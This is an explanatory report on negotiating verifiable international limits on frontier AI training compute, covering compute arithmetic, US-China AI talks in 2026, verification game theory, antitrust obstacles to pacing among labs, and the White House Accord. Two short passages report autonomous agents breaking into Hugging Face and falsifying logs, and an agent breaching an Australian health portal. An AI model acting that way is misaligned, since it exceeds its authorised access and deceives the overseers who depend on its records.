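# Negotiating verifiable international limits on frontier AI training compute

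## What a limit on training compute is and why it would need checking

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far. A developer (a company or state body that trains such models) needs a vast amount of computation to make one. Under an international limit on training compute, states would agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Published proposals usually add duties to declare large training runs and admit outside evaluators. No binding agreement of this kind exists.

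Researchers outside government have drafted treaty articles to limit training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a compute threshold and supervise those in a band below it. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the text in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian research organisation that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute, in a treaty open to every state. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.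 Training above its threshold would stay legal, but public AI safety institutes would audit the model as it develops, and states would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

No state has adopted any of the three. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such agreements might end, still lists all three as proposals.

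### Training, inference and the machines that do both

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model data, measures how far the output is from the target, slightly adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap, and repeats this until the developer stops it. Engineers call the long first stage, which uses huge datasets, pre-training. Shorter rounds of post-training usually follow, to sharpen the model for particular uses. Scher and colleagues count both stages as training.

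Inference is the use of a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to turn an input into an output, as when a chatbot answers a question. The developer can run many copies of one trained model at the same time.

Training AI models and serving them to customers both run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Many descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train AI around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). To train a frontier model, a developer links thousands of these chips inside a data centre, a site full of computers with a heavy supply of power and cooling. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and anyone who wants to police training has to take that into account.

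### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People often confuse the two units because the abbreviations look alike, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

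Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a rating of 312 trillion operations a second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That figure assumes that the chip works flat out for the whole week, and real chips don't: they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. So the full formula has four factors:

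training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds

Take 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and suppose that the developer gets 40% of the peak out of them. Together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost a little over $300 million.)

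Hardware and time trade off against each other. If the 40% holds, 100,000 chips finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three days, and 1,000 chips finish it in nine and a half months. A limit on training compute is therefore different from a limit on data centre size, because a developer with a small cluster can reach the same total by training for longer.

A legal limit on "operations" is ambiguous until the drafters specify a number format, because chips can store a number in more or fewer bits and process shorter numbers faster. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either 16-bit equivalents or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by training with numbers shorter than 16 bits.

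### Why negotiators look to compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, as well as human skill. Chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are files and ideas that anyone who has them can copy almost for free. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on this difference, and later proposals have largely adopted the same argument. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and a state can stop one at the border. The operations used in training can also be counted, as the formula above illustrates.

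Few firms can make the chips, either. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the scientists' own view, not the UN's. A few companies also dominate chip design and the production of the machines that print the circuits. If these firms and their governments cooperated, the parties to an agreement could track new chips from the factory onwards.

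At least as important, a developer can estimate a run's total compute before it starts, because it knows roughly how many chips it has booked and for how long. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but fall back on compute because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing only finished models would be too late for a rule meant to prevent dangerous ones from being created.

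Training compute also gives some indication of a model's ability. Researchers have found that prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. On fairness, Heim and Koessler add that the cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to its use, so a high threshold affects the richest developers and leaves universities and small firms alone.

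### Compute as a proxy for capability

The main weakness of a compute limit is that nobody fears the arithmetic itself. The worry is about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. The relation between the two also moves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute under an unchanged training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Better methods raise b over time, so capability keeps rising even if a treaty freezes compute.

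Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take a tenth as much in a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. Finke concludes that a compute cap would not pause AI development even if states set it below current practice.

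A limit on training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer can give the model more compute per question, so that it reasons for longer or produces many answers and keeps the best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that observed performance depends on both the model and how much inference compute the tester allows. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in existing law do not count inference compute, although capability increasingly comes from the stage after training.

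How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want them used as a first filter to pick out which models regulators should examine, and they advise against using the number alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a filter flags a harmless model, its developer loses some time to paperwork and tests. A ban would prevent that model from being trained at all, while still allowing a dangerous model that used less compute than the limit. Scher and colleagues want a ban, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than a cap on compute.

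### What states could promise, and how firmly

A compute threshold has no effect without a rule for training runs that exceed it. A cap prohibits those runs. A duty to notify allows them but requires the developer or its government to declare them to another party or an international body. A duty to admit evaluators gives outside testers the right to examine the model, its training or the developer's safety measures.

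An international cap on training compute would go well beyond the best-known laws with compute thresholds, which require reporting and testing above the threshold but don't ban training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the provider to notify the European Commission and evaluate the model. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and share test results.

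Promises differ in legal force too. In a voluntary pledge, a developer or a government announces what it intends to do, and it can change its mind without breaking the law. A political commitment is a joint undertaking between governments, such as a declaration, that each expects the others to honour but that creates no legal obligation. A treaty creates obligations under international law, and states usually have to ratify it at home. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

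Some treaties, such as the UN climate convention, are framework conventions, which deliberately set only a general aim and leave the specific duties to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report that those who propose thresholds mostly want a treaty to enforce them, while others think ratification is infeasible in the near future and would rather build on standards, codes of conduct and existing institutions.

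Whether a limit is a treaty or a political commitment may matter less than it seems. No court or police force can make the United States or China halt a training run. Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which a political commitment also puts at stake. A treaty's practical advantage is probably that it specifies each party's obligations and sets up a way to check whether they are met.

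### Why a promise is not enough

If a state fears a rival's AI, a limit on training compute helps it only if the rival complies, and it might gain even more by cheating while the rival complies. Both sides know this. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A limit therefore needs verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its commitments.

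Outsiders can check the hardware terms in the formula more easily than they can check how the hardware was used. They can find out the number of chips and their peak speed from sales records, power consumption and visits. But the best evidence of how long the chips ran, how hard, and on what job is in the developer's own logs. An inspector who has counted 10,000 H100-class chips knows that they cannot have performed more than about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The inspector cannot tell from the count whether the chips were used that month to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

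Counting chips can still rule out many large training runs. Sixteen H100s, running at 40% of their peak, would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues rely on this kind of arithmetic when they propose leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and requiring larger ones to be in declared facilities. An illegal run on the unmonitored chips would be too slow to be practical, provided that nobody secretly links many small clusters.

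Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as easy to measure, report and verify looks too optimistic for states that distrust each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that outsiders can verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference. But it adds that geopolitical rivals would need hardware that detects tampering, and joint audits to confirm that the hardware contains no secret backdoors. For checks inside the chips themselves, the Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

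## What the United States, China and other states want, and how far talks have got

A cap on training compute most needs the agreement of the United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models. Each government will compare a cap with its alternatives. The United States can try to keep its lead and go on restricting China's access to advanced chips, while China can develop its own chips and spread AI through its economy. Neither has said it would prefer a cap, and their official talks have so far dealt with other subjects.

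### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in November 2023, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Woodside, California. They sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

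Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI, in Peru in November 2024, though accounts of it differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes an agreement on the importance of human control over those weapons. The second version is less restrictive, since it would let an officer use AI to sift radar data as long as a person decides whether to launch. Neither version covers AI training. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

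Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, changed that in the spring of 2026. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks and government databases. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen.

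In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The leaders had agreed to resume talks two months earlier, and the White House had already suggested an emergency channel, but the break-in probably strengthened the case for one. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites the break-in as an example of the risk. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely reason to use the channel.

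The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade negotiations, according to the commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry's account and the White House fact sheet, which calls the November session the "next exchange", conflict with some reports that call it the inaugural one, such as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

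The fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents at home before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

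Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The evidence for this agreement is thin. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"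 for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of one unless either government publishes a text.

The governments had also promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave the date as the 27th. Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the session as upcoming on the 24th. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or, if it did, what it produced. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

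None of the outcomes announced from Geneva to Shenzhen commits either country to limit or slow training, and the other parts of a compute agreement are missing too. The incident channel is for problems that have already happened, not for declaring large training runs, and officials can exchange advice on testing without giving foreign evaluators access to a model.

### Washington's case for refusing restraints

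At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that a few days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because American companies would then find it harder to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

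Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that many US policymakers want to go faster because they think the winner of the AI race will take everything. If they are right, a leading country that accepts a cap gives up what it most wants. Bessent says that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead is the best defence against them, an argument that does not depend on the winner taking everything.

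American officials also worry about getting a bad deal. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and gets easier terms. Washington now believes that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under Barack Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. Officials also object to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar performance far more cheaply. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. A compute cap would do little to stop distillation, because training the copy takes much less compute than training the original.

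The administration is still working on its alternative to a deal while it talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the changes also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent says there have been few Chinese orders for it.

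The American position is somewhat flexible. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, and he calls AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, as do several Chinese experts. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The administration had little interest in talks before Mythos, which led it to want a hotline, but a hotline is a much smaller step than a cap on training compute.

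### What Beijing fears and what it asks for

Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States already denies China the best chips, and a cap that held both countries at their current levels would keep China behind.

How much China would lose under a cap depends on why it is behind. Sullivan and Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, say Beijing cares less than Silicon Valley about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. They say it would rather use AI in factories and robots. Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He says the heads of leading Chinese labs have complained openly about their shortage of compute, and that some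 fear they will never catch up.

China would give up little by accepting a high cap if Kennedy is right. If Remler is right, a high cap would still constrain American developers first, because Chinese developers lack the chips to reach it. But China would lose the chance to overtake them later by scaling up, and its data centres would have to admit inspectors immediately. American negotiators also have to contend with suspicion among some people in the US AI community that China's talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme.

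China's public statements call for both developing and controlling AI. At the White House in September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, has talked of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. This position allows for testing and safeguards but does not include an offer to slow development.

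The most concrete Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster. In October it published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November session could discuss. The piece proposes that the two countries first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. These rules would be firmer than anything in the September fact sheet. Graded risks could in time support graded responses, such as a phone call for a minor incident and a pause in training for a serious one, but Yuyuan Tantian does not propose that last step.

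Chinese scholars are mostly open to talks but wary of broad agreements. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards an effective framework. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on how to evaluate models.

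Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept a passive role in review or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined on its own. China would therefore probably reject a compute cap enforced by American inspectors under American rules, even if the cap were high. It would be more likely to accept joint inspection teams and jointly written test methods.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the two governments can agree to. He argues that neither wants to stop because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In November the leaders added an unwritten understanding on military AI while Washington tightened its chip rules, which mostly supports his view. Still, a similar forecast made in early 2026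 would have ruled out even the dialogue. McGuire does see value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Chip suppliers and middle powers

Some other governments could help enforce a cap because they have authority over companies in the AI chip supply chain, although they can't halt a training run in the United States or China. Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands to ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. South Korean firms make much of the memory that goes into AI chips. These governments could require their companies to share production and sales records with an inspectorate, which could then compare the chips a country declares with the chips it received. They could also block exports to a state that broke the agreement.

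The same governments could badly weaken a treaty by staying outside it, since a supplier that sold without keeping records would leave the inspectors with an incomplete count. Taiwan is a special problem because Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Inspectors might have to get TSMC's records another way, perhaps through a contract with the company.

States that host data centres also matter. The new US rules on remote access exist because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country without buying restricted chips. A developer could get round a cap the same way, by splitting its work between inspected sites at home and rented machines in a country that never signed. A cap therefore needs either the consent of the main host states or export rules strict enough to keep large clusters out of states that don't sign.

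Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic weight but little or no frontier AI development of their own, have less reason to block an agreement and some reasons to join one. American and Chinese models can harm them even though they had no say in how those models were made. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of technological powers. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and then take it to the UN. Wider membership would make an agreement look fairer and leave fewer places to hide training runs. It would also slow the drafting, so Washington and Beijing have good reason to settle the main terms before they invite other states.

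### When verification can make restraint worthwhile

Suppose each government must choose between restraint (observing a cap) and racing. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. In this version, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
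| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Even if a perfect inspector proved that China was observing the cap, the United States would still do better by racing, so knowing what the other side is doing does not solve the problem in this game.

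The two sides are in an assurance game if each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, perhaps because both think that a race could end in disaster.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Washington's best choice now depends on what it expects China to do. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that China will restrain itself:

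expected score for restraint = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

expected score for racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If Washington puts *p* at 40%, it races, even though it would rather have a deal. This is the case that verification can solve by itself, because inspections that raise Washington's estimate to 80% make restraint the better choice. The same holds for China.

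The more a government fears being the only one to hold back, the more confident it must be that the other side will too. If the United States scores holding back alone at −5 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 87.5% sure that China will hold back before doing so itself.

Verification can help in the prisoner's dilemma too, provided that violations bring a response. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing again before the cheat gains anything. Cheating then scores 4 if it goes undetected and 2 if it is caught, an average of 4 − 2*d*. Restraint scores 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above one half. At 80%, cheating averages 2.4, and each side has a reason to hold back if the other does. This result depends on a quick and believable response, which is much harder to arrange than an inspection.

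Verification cannot help if a government prefers a race between both countries to restraint by both. If the 3s and 2s in the prisoner's dilemma table are swapped, a government that cheats gets 3 even when it is certain to be caught, compared with 2 for restraint. Trump's public remarks fit this preference best, as does the belief that the winner takes all. If the remarks reflect what the administration wants, better verification will not persuade it to sign. It would have to come to see the race itself as more dangerous, as it apparently began to do after Mythos.

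China's scores are harder to guess because its main complaint is about the terms of restraint. Beijing might score a cap that preserves the American lead at only 2 and one that comes with looser export controls at 3, though Washington would count looser controls as a loss.

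## How AI developers can be bound

Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states, but they would have to carry out any limit on training compute that governments sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals run the clusters, keep the logs of what the chips were doing, and know better than any official how much compute their next model needs. They would also bear much of the cost of idle chips and late products. A government that signs without consulting them may commit to a limit it doesn't know how to implement.

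Developers could make an agreement with each other or with their own government. States could also agree to a treaty and turn it into national law that every developer must obey. So far, American developers have only made pledges and signed an accord with the White House.

### What the companies have pledged

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen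 to Slow AI Development?*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't commit their employers. They also asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators (outsiders with an employee's access), that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but neither pledge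 limits training compute.

Anthropic's record shows how easily a company can withdraw a pledge. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, in a statement quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Companies thus face the same assurance game as governments.

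Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a rule that its researchers must wait 14 days after they finish training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make the next one more capable. Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his argument). Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models in the meantime.

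Appeals to the whole industry have not worked either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The companies would need to make a binding agreement with each other to get that confidence, and American law may forbid this.

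### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to restrict output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, includes joint limits on training compute among the arrangements that raise antitrust questions.

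The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead's example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, a court has no agreement to condemn, but nothing obliges the companies to pause. They could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk. The clauses on notification, verification and penalties for defectors that would make a pause credible are also the best evidence that an unlawful agreement exists.

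Safety is also not a reliable defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers still have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the plaintiff's loss. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities choose not to. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

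Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, which would remove the legal risk for the conduct it covered. But an exemption would only permit companies to bind themselves, so a developer that preferred to race could stay out. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption. Many would prefer guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter would reassure companies about the Justice Department, but not about state or private lawsuits.

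Amodei mentions government mediation as an alternative to a waiver. Officials could convene the companies, set the agenda and keep the conversation away from prices and product plans. That would make the meetings harder to portray as collusion, but having an official chair them doesn't make an output restriction lawful. Felstead argues that a statute ordering developers to stop at a given threshold would largely solve the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption before it acts on safety. He is right about steps that each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but probably wrong about a joint cap.

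Critics suspect that the companies want a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a constraint and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few labs from one country writing the rules under a waiver. A high compute cap would spare small firms, but the leader would have a commercial reason to favor it because it would also stop a rich challenger from overtaking the leader by training a bigger model.

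An American exemption would not constrain Chinese developers. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer expect that position to soften if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up. CNA reported that administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December and announced dates for these controls.

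| Layer | Its task | Milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Track whether models behave as intended in training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the monitoring works and fix what doesn't | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
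| Independent board committee | Review the audit reports and enforce repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its board decides how to respond to the findings. None of the four layers limits compute or lets an outside authority halt a training run. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some of the signatories were already taking some of these steps.

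Existing law might give the promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told the public that it was complying with the Accord when it wasn't, the FTC could perhaps treat that as deception. This wouldn't cover a company that openly abandoned the Accord, because it would have made no false statement.

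Companies may well abandon their commitments when the president changes. In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories whether they would keep theirs, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

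A government could make limits on training a condition of its public contracts with AI developers. A court can enforce such a condition, but it binds only companies that want the contract.

The Accord may prove most useful as preparation for a law. It states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could pass a bill, though the White House might resist. By then the companies should have auditors in place. An auditor who already knows a developer's training systems could learn to check its compute totals fairly quickly.

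### From a treaty article to a licence

A treaty binds states, which must then impose its obligations on their companies, in the United States usually through an act of Congress. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires every party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do. American chemical companies report to the Commerce Department, the government compiles its national declaration from their reports, and international inspectors may visit private plants.

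Suppose a treaty banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration. A national statute would make it an offence to exceed the cap and would require a licence to operate any large cluster. As conditions of the licence, the licensing agency would require developers to file a plan before each large run, report the running total of compute every week, keep the logs for inspectors, and stop at the cap. A developer using 100,000 H100-class chips at 40% of their peak would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a week and reach the cap on the 29th day. The agency would have received four weekly reports by then and could compare them with the site's electricity use. It would send the other parties to the treaty a summary without the trade secrets.

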